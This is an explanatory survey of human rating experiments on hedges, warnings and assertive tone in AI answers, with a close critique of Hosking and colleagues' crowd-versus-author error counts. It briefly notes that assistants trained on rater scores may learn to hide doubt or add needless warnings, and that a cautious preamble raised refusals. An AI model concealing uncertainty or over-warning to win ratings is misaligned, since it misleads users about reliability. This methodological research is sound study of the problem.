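# Human Rating Experiments on Hedging, Confidence and Caution in AI Answers

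## Raters, preference data and cautious language

In human rating experiments on cautious language, researchers change how an AI answer sounds, try to keep its substance the same, and ask people to judge the result. The change may be a word such as "probably", a sentence such as "this is not medical advice", or a vague reply in place of a direct one. The raters may be paid crowdworkers, experts in the subject, or ordinary study participants. Their reactions matter outside the study because AI developers train assistants on similar judgments. An assistant trained on these scores may learn to conceal doubt if raters mark answers down for admitting it, or to warn about everything if they mark answers up for carrying a warning.

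### How raters score answers

The simplest way to rate answers is on an absolute scale. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to imagine they had sent the request and to score each answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by how happy they would be to receive it. Raters chose their own criteria. Another group used a yes/no checklist of errors, such as getting a fact wrong, self-contradiction or refusing a reasonable request, and was told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers barred anyone from doing both tasks because checking for errors may affect the overall score a person gives.

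In other studies, raters choose between answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Choices like these make up most preference data, the records of which answers raters chose. When ten of the participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. Such noise makes any effect of a single hedge harder to detect.

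Some projects use all of these instruments at once. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA. Their guidelines have raters score each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, among other things, tick boxes for particular faults, and then choose between the two answers. Several of the rules bear directly on cautious language:

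- If a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the reply that addresses the uncertainty.
- If two replies seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one, which counts against any sentence of caution that the rater finds empty.
- Raters flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset has little to offer on warnings in the very places where warnings are most common.

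The raters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), more than 3,600 people in five countries, had no such rubric and were told to follow their own opinions. "Raters preferred A" can therefore mean either that people liked A or that A complied better with a rubric, and readers need to know which before interpreting a preference for or against hedges.

### From choices to an assistant

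The standard way to use these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) breaks it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow requests. They collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which predicts how raters would score an answer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

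The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

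A good deal of information disappears on the way. Developers usually reduce a graded choice to a bare "A won", as Lambert notes, so a faint preference for A's tone can weigh as much as strong alarm at an error in B. The winning answer need not be correct, either. It only has to look better than the one beside it, and sometimes both are wrong. The standard training signal also contains no reason for the choice. (Developers now use AI models as judges too, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest assistants.)

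### One answer in five versions

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to sleep better. Here is a short plain answer, with four altered versions.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Afternoon coffee keeps you awake at night. Have your last cup before noon. |
| More assertive | Afternoon coffee definitely keeps you awake at night. Have your last cup before noon. |
| Hedged | Afternoon coffee probably keeps you awake at night. Have your last cup before noon. |
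| With a warning | Afternoon coffee keeps you awake at night. Have your last cup before noon. This is not medical advice, and lasting sleep problems can be a sign of illness. |
| Deflecting | Sleep is different for everyone, and many habits affect it. A calm evening is always a good start. |

Assertiveness is how confident the wording of an answer is, regardless of its accuracy. Linguists call words that raise it, such as "definitely", boosters, and words that lower it, such as "probably", hedges. Hyland, in *Disciplines and Discourses*, defines hedges as devices that "withhold complete commitment to a proposition", and boosters as devices that express certainty in it. A plain statement has neither. Assertiveness can also come from the tone of a whole answer, which may be authoritative without any boosters.

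A hedge is not in itself a sign of poor work. Hyland found about two and a half times as many hedges as boosters in 240 research articles. Language can also express degrees of confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes sentences that five people each rated from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded. They gave 85 to 95 to a sentence beginning "I'm positive that", 70 to 85 to a plain statement, and 45 to 65 to a sentence containing "If I recall correctly, it might have been". Because the sentences were about different facts, the ratings illustrate a range of confidence but don't isolate the effect of each phrase.

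Researchers define hedging differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short word list, with "might", "perhaps", "probably" and a few others as hedges, and "clearly", "certainly" and similar words as markers of confidence. A match is discarded if "not" or another negative comes just before it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* has a much broader list of hedging types that includes "often" and "many", although those words usually change how much a sentence claims rather than how committed the speaker is to it.

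Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, separate the content of an assertion (the claim) from its force (the speaker's commitment to the claim), and point out that one word, such as "probably", can affect either. If someone asks who left the party, the reply "Jane probably left the party" is a weakened claim that Jane left. If someone asks who *probably* left the party, the same reply is a full-strength claim about a probability. The hedged sleep answer has the same two readings. "Probably" may express doubt about coffee, or it may firmly state that coffee has this effect on most people. On the second reading, the hedged answer makes a different claim from the plain one, and arguably a truer one. Coffee does not keep everybody awake, so a rater could reasonably give the hedged answer a higher mark for accuracy.

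A warning, by contrast, adds text about risk or the limits of the answer without changing how firmly the claim about coffee is stated. An answer can be both assertive and full of warnings ("this definitely works, but see a doctor first"). Warnings also add length and often information. The one in the table, for example, mentions illness, which the plain answer does not.

The deflecting version leaves out the coffee altogether. A deflection steers away from the request or blurs it, with or without saying that something is missing. "I can't advise on sleep problems" would be an open deflection; the one in the table gives no sign that it leaves anything out. Its wording is confident ("A calm evening is always a good start"), but it barely answers the question. Of the four alterations, only deflection changes the content of the plain answer by design, so a rater who prefers the plain answer may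 simply want the information.

### What a rating measures

Studies of cautious wording use at least six different outcomes, often under overlapping names.

Perceived accuracy is how correct raters think an answer is, which may differ from how correct it is. Overall quality combines accuracy with everything else a rater cares about, so a quality score is a poor count of errors. Wang and colleagues' guidelines give the example of two replies to a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets the date and city right but names the wrong winner. The first should rank higher, despite having more mistakes, because it correctly answers the user's question. Satisfaction is how pleased a person is with an answer, and the "how happy would you be" question that Hosking and colleagues used for overall quality comes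 close to measuring it.

Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed participants hard questions about capital cities with the opening words of an AI reply, and had them either rely on the reply or mark the question to look up later. In further rounds, relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up scored zero, so the best strategy was sometimes not to rely on the reply. More reliance is good only when the answers are correct, but a higher satisfaction score is usually treated as good regardless of the answer.

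Perceived safety, finally, is how harmless raters think an answer is, as opposed to the harm it could cause or enable.

A result on one of these outcomes can't be assumed to hold for the others, as the sleep answers show. A hedge might annoy people and so lower satisfaction, leave perceived accuracy unchanged, and still send more readers off to check. The warning might raise perceived safety even though the advice about coffee is identical. The deflection makes almost no claims that could be false, so it might pass an error checklist but do badly on helpfulness. A study that measured only one outcome could not rule out such effects on the others.

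Average trust scores can also mislead. Suppose hedges lower the mean score for correct answers from 4 to 3 and the mean for wrong answers from 3 to 2. Raters have become more cautious but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because their discrimination, the gap between the two means, is still one point.

Researchers can record some of these judgments separately. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the MultiPref dataset, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judge every pair of answers, and each gives separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. If a dataset records only a single overall choice, later analysis cannot fully recover the individual judgments.

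### Why ordinary preference data cannot settle the matter

Counting the hedges in the winning and losing answers of existing preference data is a sensible place to start. Zhou and colleagues made a count of this kind, for hedges and boosters, in several public datasets. A count across thousands of comparisons can show which side has more hedges, but it can't show why the losing answers lost, so experiments are still needed.

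The trouble is that hedges do not fall on answers at random. A model may well hedge more when it is less likely to be right. Imagine that half of all hedged answers are correct, against 90% of plain ones, and that raters care only about correctness. They have no feelings about "probably" at all, and toss a coin when both answers are right or both wrong. Pair a random hedged answer with a random plain one:

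- The hedged answer alone is correct 5% of the time, and wins.
- The plain answer alone is correct 45% of the time, and wins.
- The other 50% are ties, which split evenly.

Raters in this imaginary case don't dislike hedges, but the plain answer wins 70% of the comparisons, so anyone looking at the totals would conclude that they do. A real dislike of hedging could also go unnoticed in the totals if hedges tended to appear in the more thorough answers.

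This is confounding: the wording varies together with something else that also affects the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set it out for reward models, and the logic is the same for human raters. Let R be the score, and let W be 1 if an answer contains a hedge and 0 if it doesn't. The simple comparison estimates

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0],

the average score of hedged answers minus the average score of the rest. The effect of the hedge itself is

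E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same answer with the hedge and without it. More data will make the estimate of the first quantity more precise, but will not turn it into the second. A million comparisons have the same problem as a thousand.

Statistical adjustment is of limited help because the qualities of an answer tend to be correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, report that scores for truthfulness and for following instructions correlate at 0.63 in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with AI-written ratings. The stronger the correlation, the fewer answers have one quality without the other, and analysts need such answers to separate the effects of the two. Raters can also be a confounder, because in many datasets the person who writes the request also judges the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give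 the hypothetical example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon. The same problem could arise with hedging, since experts may ask the questions that draw hedged answers and may also mind hedges least.

Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of the effect is uncertain in their assertiveness scores. Assertive answers may actually be better, or raters may perceive good answers as more assertive.

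Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers deliberately change one feature of an answer. For cautious language, that means a content-controlled comparison between answers that differ only in wording or tone. If raters still prefer the plain version when the facts, advice and level of detail match, weaker content in the cautious version cannot be the reason. Deleting the word "probably" is not enough to create such a pair, because doing so may change the claim.

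## What it takes to hold content fixed

In a content-controlled comparison, the target quantity is the effect of the hedge itself, which Reber and colleagues define for reward models. With human raters, it is

E[S(a, hedged)] − E[S(a, plain)],

where S is the score a rater gives answer a in that style, and E is the average over raters and answers. A negative number means that hedging costs an answer points.

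The average effect of hedging depends on which answers a researcher starts from. One researcher might add hedges to answers that an assistant normally gives plainly, and another might remove hedges from answers that it normally hedges. Reber and colleagues treat these as separate effects and found that they can differ substantially for reward models. They may also differ for people. Raters might mark down "Paris is probably the capital of France" for its needless hedge and "It will rain three weeks from Thursday" for lacking one.

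Randomly assigning raters to versions accounts for differences between raters, but not for unintended differences between the versions. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomize only whole texts, although they want to study one feature within them. If the hedged version is also shorter, the experiment measures the combined effect of hedging and brevity.

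### Four ways to make the pair

The simplest method is to add a fixed phrase to an answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recorded conversations in which a person tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place. They added an expression of uncertainty to some of the AI's messages and left the rest of the wording alone. Message length stayed nearly the same, averaging 37.7 words in the hedged condition and 36.4 in the matching unhedged one. But a tentative phrase sounds odd in an otherwise confident paragraph, and raters may mark the answer down for that mismatch rather than for the uncertainty. The phrase also starts to look like boilerplate when it is repeated in answer after answer.

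Another option is to have a model answer the question again in a different tone. Each answer then reads naturally, but the content may change along with the tone. When Hosking and colleagues asked models to sound cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims.

Researchers can instead give a model the finished answer and ask it to change only the tone. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, started from a neutral answer and had a model work in phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "Undoubtedly". They also specified one citation and one key fact for short answers, and at least two of each for detailed ones. This is a sensible precaution, but "at least two" is loose enough that a hedged version with two facts and an assertive one with four would both meet it.

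Models are not very reliable at changing only one thing, which makes them awkward tools for experiments on hedging. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, and found that the meaning shifted even when they asked for only grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and the "perhaps" was missing. The prompts also contained an expert's feedback on each essay, which probably encouraged larger changes than a request for grammar corrections alone would have.

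Explicitly instructing a model to preserve the meaning doesn't guarantee that it will, either. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) included this instruction in its rewriting prompt, and human annotators judged 81.8% of the rewritten claims consistent with the originals. About one rewrite in five may therefore have changed the claim, but the annotators' agreement on which ones was low (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a milder problem in restaurant reviews, where rewriting for style often kept the restaurant and the dish but could introduce odd grammar and meanings.

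Finally, researchers can write both versions by hand. This lets them control every word and count the claims as they go, but it is slow, so the set of answers tends to be small. The writer also usually knows the study's hypothesis, and can easily write the cautious version less well without meaning to.

| Method | What it keeps well | What tends to slip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Claims, detail and most of the length | Fluency, and the fit between the phrase and the rest |
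| New answer in another tone | Fluency | Length, detail, number of claims, and sometimes the answer itself |
| Rewrite by a model | Topic and most claims | Polish, length, and now and then the meaning |
| Writing by hand | Claims and advice | Variety, and neutrality between the versions |

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed a partial remedy for bad rewrites, which they call RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). The idea is to put both versions through the rewriting model, so that both pick up its habits. For an answer that starts out plain, the steps are:

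1. Ask the model to add hedges and change nothing else.
2. Give it the hedged version and ask it to remove the hedges and change nothing else.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the new plain version from the score of the hedged one. The original drops out of the comparison.
4. Do the same for many answers and average the differences.

In symbols, if Re(y, 1) is answer y rewritten with hedges and Re(y, 0) is the answer rewritten without them, the difference for one answer is

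S(Re(y, 1)) − S(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

For an answer that starts out hedged, the model removes the hedges first and then puts them back.

A deliberately artificial test by Reber and colleagues shows why the second rewrite helps. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, and then measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The effect should be zero. One review full of typos scored −7.6. When the rewriting model changed its opening to a consonant, it also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly attribute the two-point difference to the vowel. The model then rewrote the review again to start with a vowel. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

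Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must be equally likely whether the model is adding the feature or removing it, and they must have the same effect on the score whether or not the feature is present. Even then, the errors cancel only over many answers, so any single pair a rater sees may still be badly matched.

For hedging, the assumption that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction looks doubtful. Adding hedges makes an answer longer, while removing them makes it shorter. A model told to remove doubt may also delete a real qualification, such as "in most adults". Some of Reber and colleagues' examples go wrong in a similar way. One answer called potatoes, tomatoes and okra popular choices. Asked for a more negative tone, the model called them unpopular, which is a different factual claim. Asked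 to make the tone positive again, it called them unique and exciting. Rewriting twice can't cancel a factual change that comes with only one of the tones.

RATE was designed for reward models, but people can also rate its pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three human judgments on each of 100 such pairs for every feature they studied, including vagueness. Their instructions called for the vague version to cover a wider range of points with little detail on any of them, and for the specific version to go into more depth on the most relevant point. This is a reasonable way to study vague answers, but it doesn't hold content fixed, because the two versions contain different information by design.

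### A hedge is part of the content

Even with perfect rewriting, a researcher can't vary a hedge and hold all the information constant, because "probably X" and "X" are different claims. If X turns out to be false, someone who said "X" was wrong, but someone who said "probably X" may have judged the odds correctly.

A good deal can stay constant, though. Take an invented answer: "The library closes at six this Friday, according to its website. Get there by five." The hedged version is "I think the library closes at six this Friday, according to its website. Get there by five." Three things are the same in both:

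- the proposition (the library closes at six this Friday)
- the evidence (the website)
- the advice (get there by five).

The two answers in a pair can share the same proposition, evidence and advice, but their stated confidence has to differ. An experiment that compares them therefore measures the effect of stated confidence, which is a narrower and more accurate description than "the effect of wording alone".

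The choice of proposition also matters. The library either closes at six this Friday or it doesn't, so a hedge on that claim can only express doubt. The coffee answer is a poorer test item because its "probably" can be read in two ways.

Readers will also draw conclusions that the researcher never put in the text. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe this problem in political science in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Researchers call an imaginary country "a democracy" to study the effect of democracy, but the label also changes people's beliefs about where the country is. Hedging can similarly change readers' opinion of the evidence even when the text holds that evidence constant. Someone who reads "I think the library closes at six" may suspect that the website is out of date or that the assistant never looked at it.

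If the experiment is meant to measure how people respond to hedges, their suspicions are part of the response. But the suspicions are a confounder if it is meant to measure whether people dislike the sound of a hedge, apart from anything they learn from it, and it is hard to see how a rating experiment could remove them entirely.

A hedge added by a researcher may also be unwarranted. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's internal certainty, the probability it assigns to its answer, from the assertiveness of its language. A researcher who adds "I think" at random changes the assertiveness but not the internal certainty. Raters don't know the hedge was added at random, so they can reasonably read it as a sign that the model is less certain.

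A rater can even mark down a hedge for good reason. Readers might take the plain sentence about the library to express 80% confidence and the hedged one 60%. A standard way to score such forecasts is by their squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, with lower scores being better. If the library does close at six, the plain sentence scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the hedged one (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.36. A rater who knew the closing time and used this rule would prefer the plain version of a true answer and the hedged version of a false one.

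### Crossing hedging with truth

To interpret a penalty for hedging, researchers need to know whether the answers were correct. The natural design crosses hedging with truth, so raters see plain true, hedged true, plain false and hedged false answers. Hedges must be equally common on true and false answers, or raters could use them to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Here are two invented studies of this kind, with ratings from 1 to 5 and equal numbers of true and false answers.

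| | Plain, true | Plain, false | Hedged, true | Hedged, false | Effect of hedging on the average | Discrimination, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 → 1.2 |
| Study B | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 | −1.0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |

In study A, hedging lowers the average rating by 1.0, from 4.2 to 3.2. Ratings fall by only 0.6 for true answers but by 1.4 for false ones, so the gap between them triples. This could happen if a hedge prompts raters to look again and they find the errors in false answers, while true answers lose less. In study B, hedging also lowers the average rating by 1.0, but raters can barely tell true answers from false ones once the answers are hedged.

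A study with no truth condition would find in both cases that raters penalize hedging by one point. Calling that penalty a bias implies that it moved the ratings away from where they ought to be, which the average can't show. In study A, the raters who saw hedged answers were better judges than those who saw plain ones. The average also depends on the mix of true and false answers. If 90% of the answers in study A had been true, the penalty would have been 0.68 points, even with raters judging true and false answers exactly as before.

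Using only correct answers leaves a similar gap. Wu and colleagues deliberately made the AI always right in their fact-checking task so that differences in accuracy wouldn't obscure the effect of tone. Across that task and another about opinions, people moved their beliefs toward the AI's position by 15.6 points after a plain answer and 10.6 points after a hedged one, on a 0–100 scale. For the factual claims, less movement toward the AI meant less movement toward the truth. The same reluctance would have protected people if the AI had been wrong, but the experiment couldn't measure how much.

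Poelitz and colleagues did include wrong answers, and their results are a reason not to treat study A as typical. They asked 210 people to judge, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the AI had picked the right puzzle piece. In one condition, the researchers, who knew the right pieces, put hedges only on wrong choices. Discrimination was 27.7 points, against 16.8 with no hedges, but the gain was not statistically significant. It also shows less than it seems to, because every hedge in this condition marked an error, so people could have done well simply by trusting the hedges.

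In another condition, hedges appeared wherever the AI's measured uncertainty was high. About 69% of the hedged choices were wrong, but so were about 64% of all choices, so hedging was almost unrelated to whether a choice was correct, and the condition came close to a true crossed design. Compared with the same choices unhedged, ratings of correct choices fell from 81.9 to 59.3, while ratings of wrong ones fell only from 61.5 to 51.9. The gap between them shrank from 20.4 points to 7.4, as in study B. Only 13 of the hedged choices were correct, so the exact figures are imprecise. Still, the result is evidence that a badly placed hedge can lower ratings of good answers more than ratings of bad ones.

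### Checking the change

A manipulation check tests whether raters perceived the change that the researchers meant to make. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) notes that when specific words define a feature, it is reasonable to assume that readers spot them. Tone is less obvious, so researchers have to ask raters about it. Poelitz and colleagues had people rate how confident the AI sounded separately from how likely it was to be right. The well-placed hedges lowered apparent confidence from 85.7 to 58.5, so people noticed them. A more precise description of the chosen piece left apparent confidence unchanged but lowered the ratings of correctness, so the two questions measured different things.

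It may be better to ask a separate group how confident the answers sound, since the question could draw raters' attention to what is being tested. Hosking and colleagues did this and found that answers in simpler language also came across as less assertive, a difference they had not planned. Such judgments are inexact. When Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 coders score the assertiveness of 800 texts, an individual coder's scores typically correlated at about 0.7 with the average.

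Researchers should also check for unintended changes. Wu and colleagues asked participants which side the AI had taken on each claim. Participants were wrong 9.8% of the time, at similar rates for hedged, plain and assertive answers, which is evidence that the hedges didn't obscure the proposition. To check that evidence and advice stayed the same, independent judges can compare the two versions and flag any pair that differs in substance. They should do this before anyone looks at the ratings, so that researchers can't exclude pairs because of their results. Each pair should have several judges, because the annotators of rewritten claims agreed poorly with one another.

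Raters should be blinded, meaning that they don't know which version the researchers altered or what result they expect, since either could sway their judgments. Raters' guesses about the purpose may do little harm, however. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find did not change the effects. The risk is greater when the researchers do the rating, as they did for Bharadwaj and colleagues' vagueness pairs, which required expert knowledge that ordinary participants lacked.

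### Who sees what, and how many answers

In a between-person design, each rater sees only one condition. Raters can't compare the hedged version with the plain one, but some are stricter than others, so it takes many raters to average out those differences. In a within-person design, each rater sees every condition, so researchers can compare a person's ratings with their own ratings in other conditions. All of Wu and colleagues' 304 participants saw hedged, plain and assertive answers, each about a different claim. A researcher can rotate the versions so that one person sees answer A hedged and answer B plain, the next person sees the reverse, and nobody sees the same answer twice.

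The drawback is that raters judge each answer against the others they have seen. Poelitz and colleagues assigned each person to one condition, but the hedged conditions mixed hedged and unhedged messages, and the hedges seem to have affected how people rated the messages around them. When the hedges were well placed, people also gave lower ratings to wrong choices that had no hedge (41.5, against 55.9 in the condition without hedges). But when the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, ratings of unhedged wrong choices rose from 61.1 to 67.3, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. These differences are only descriptive, but if they hold up, the effect of a hedge depends partly on how many neighbouring answers have one.

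Any of these designs also needs several base answers, because a hedge may matter a great deal in one answer and hardly at all in another. Suppose its true effect varies across answers with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a study uses one base answer to estimate the average effect across answers in general, the standard error can't fall below 0.5, however many raters it has. With J answers the minimum is 0.5/√J, so 25 answers lower it to 0.1. Adding raters makes the result more precise only for the answers in the study.

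Wu and colleagues used a good number of claims, 120 for each task. Their statistical model allowed for differences in how persuasive the claims were to begin with, but it assumed that a hedge has the same effect on every claim. If the effect varies, their margins of error are probably too narrow for conclusions about claims outside the set.

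## Assertive wording and judgments of factual accuracy

The claim that people find assertive answers more factual than cautious ones comes mainly from a study that Hosking and colleagues presented in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The study did not tightly control the content of the answers, because models wrote new ones for every tone. Unlike most studies of tone, however, it included a separate count of the errors the answers contained.

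### Hidden instructions and three groups of raters

The idea grew out of an earlier experiment in the same paper, in which crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error. The researchers included some decoys, which were answers a model had written for a different request. A decoy should fail on relevance, but the mismatch doesn't make its facts less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the decoys. Hosking and colleagues suspected that people form a quick impression of an answer and that this impression affects how they judge each specific fault. A confident tone could contribute to that impression.

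To test this, the researchers added a hidden instruction, called a preamble, to the request. One preamble told the model to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it did not know the topic. Another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Two more changed how complex the language was, one by asking for short words suited to a child and the other by asking for an expert's technical terms. A baseline condition had none of these preambles. Raters saw the request and the answers but never the preamble.

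The requests were to summarize a news article, write a product description from a title and specifications, or answer a how-to question. The answers came from two versions of Cohere's Command, MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. These models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current assistants, but raters' habits have probably changed less.

This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored their overall quality, another checked them for seven kinds of error, and a third scored how assertive and complex each answer was. Together they supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. The third group's scores confirmed that the preambles had changed the tone as intended.

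A preamble can also change how often a model makes errors. The three authors therefore annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used the results as an "expert" estimate of the true error rates. They acknowledged that this estimate was not strictly an unbiased reference.

### More errors on paper, fewer in the eyes of the crowd

The main result is in the paper's appendix. These are the shares of answers that each side marked as containing a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

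| Preamble | Crowdworkers | Authors | Crowd minus authors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | −5.4 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | −16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | −22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | −19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | −14.3 |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the authors did under every preamble. The authors found the most errors in assertive answers and the fewest in cautious ones, while crowdworkers reported the reverse.

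A similar pattern appeared for inconsistency, which means misrepresenting something in the request, as when a summary changes what the article said. Crowdworkers reported it in 8.5% of cautious answers, 5.0% of baseline answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the authors found it in 14.6%, 15.2% and 19.3%. This is arguably better evidence than the factual errors, because the authors found almost the same rate in cautious and baseline answers, but crowdworkers reported inconsistency much more often in the cautious ones. Raters also had the request in front of them, so they didn't need outside knowledge to spot the mistake.

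### How far the gap measures bias

The gap between crowd and authors is an attempt to separate bias in the raters from real differences in accuracy between the answers. If C(s) is the share of answers in style s that the crowd marks as wrong, and T(s) is the share that really are wrong, then the effect of assertiveness on the crowd's misjudgment is

[C(assertive) − T(assertive)] − [C(cautious) − T(cautious)].

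With the authors' count as a proxy for T, this comes to −22.3 − (−5.4) = −16.9 points. For every 100 answers, the crowd undercounted errors by about 17 more when the tone was assertive than when it was cautious.

Most of that difference comes from the authors' ratings. From the cautious to the assertive answers, the rate at which the crowd marked errors fell by 4.9 points, while the authors' rate rose by about 12. The authors' percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Those totals are roughly what would remain of 60 answers per preamble after removing refusals. With these counts, a rough 95% interval for the authors' increase is about −3 to 27 points, so the true difference could be zero. The crowd's rates seem to come from the full set of answers, since one of them, 0.2% for self-contradiction, is too low to be possible with 60 answers. The gap between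 the crowd and the authors is therefore partly a difference between judgments of different answers.

The gap also widens when there are more errors to miss. If crowdworkers had always caught the same fraction of factual errors as they did at baseline, about 21%, they would have flagged 2.6% of cautious answers and 5.2% of assertive ones. The gap would then have grown from 9.9 points to 19.4 without any bias from tone, which accounts for more than half of the observed widening. But crowdworkers actually flagged more of the cautious answers (7.1%) than the assertive ones (2.2%), so something other than the number of errors affected what they flagged.

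Tone may explain the difference in ratings, but the cautious preamble also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B gave a recipe at baseline. Under the cautious preamble, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain ordinary gin, and it wrongly added that distilling removes the alcohol. A rater would have reason to mark that answer down for the missing recipe and the error, regardless of its tone.

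The cautious answers were also worse in other ways. The authors found irrelevant material in 14.6% of them, compared with 10.2% at baseline, and formatting failures in 4.2%, compared with none at baseline. Raters gave cautious answers lower quality scores than answers produced with any other preamble. If a poor impression affects responses on the factual checklist, as it did with the decoys, raters could report extra factual errors in cautious answers even if they had no objection to uncertainty itself.

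The preamble's wording adds to the problem because it called for defensiveness and apparent ignorance as well as doubt, and people have good reason to expect mistakes from a source that seems not to know its subject. The results for simple language also fit poorly with an explanation based on assertiveness alone. Simple answers came across as less assertive, so under that explanation the crowd's shortfall should have shrunk. It was instead larger than at baseline, although the difference is well within the noise.

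The exclusion of refusals is another difficulty. They made up nearly a quarter of the cautious answers, and the researchers left them out because raters find them hard to interpret. The overall conclusions hold when refusals are included, but excluding them means comparing all kinds of baseline answers with only the cautious answers in which the model attempted the request. If models refused the harder requests, the remaining cautious answers would contain fewer real errors for that reason alone. Hosking and colleagues instead attribute the low error count to the cautious answers being short, and both explanations could be true.

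The published rates don't show whether the crowd and the authors marked the same answers as wrong, and even a perfect count of true errors wouldn't settle this. The crowd's 7.1% for cautious answers might consist entirely of real errors, in which case people caught more than half of them and the cautious tone helped. It might also consist entirely of false alarms, in which case the tone made people suspicious of correct answers. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the two sets of marks answer by answer, or running an experiment that varies tone and accuracy independently.

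The experts were the authors themselves, who knew their own hypothesis and could largely tell from an answer's tone which preamble had been used. If they looked harder for errors in assertive answers, they inflated the gap. If confident wording made them less alert to errors too, the real gap is bigger than the one they reported. Outside fact-checkers would give a cleaner reference if they saw each claim rewritten as a bare statement, with the tone removed.

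The crowdworkers may have been rushing. The researchers expected the checklist group to look facts up, but they paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. This implies that raters typically spent less than three minutes reading a request and two answers, checking both answers for seven kinds of error and giving each an overall score. Few can have looked up much in that time, so the study is best read as evidence about quick judgments. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and better-motivated raters might reduce the problem.

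When the style of the answers changed in this experiment, crowdworkers' reports of factual errors moved in the opposite direction from the authors' count. That is a good reason not to treat such reports as a measure of accuracy, but it is still unknown how much of the movement was due to assertive wording.

### Assertiveness, quality and Llama 2

In the same paper, assertiveness scores correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68 across the answers, a figure that is often repeated. Complexity correlated with quality at 0.53. A correlation of 0.68 is strong for human ratings and means that the two sets of scores share a little under half their variance.

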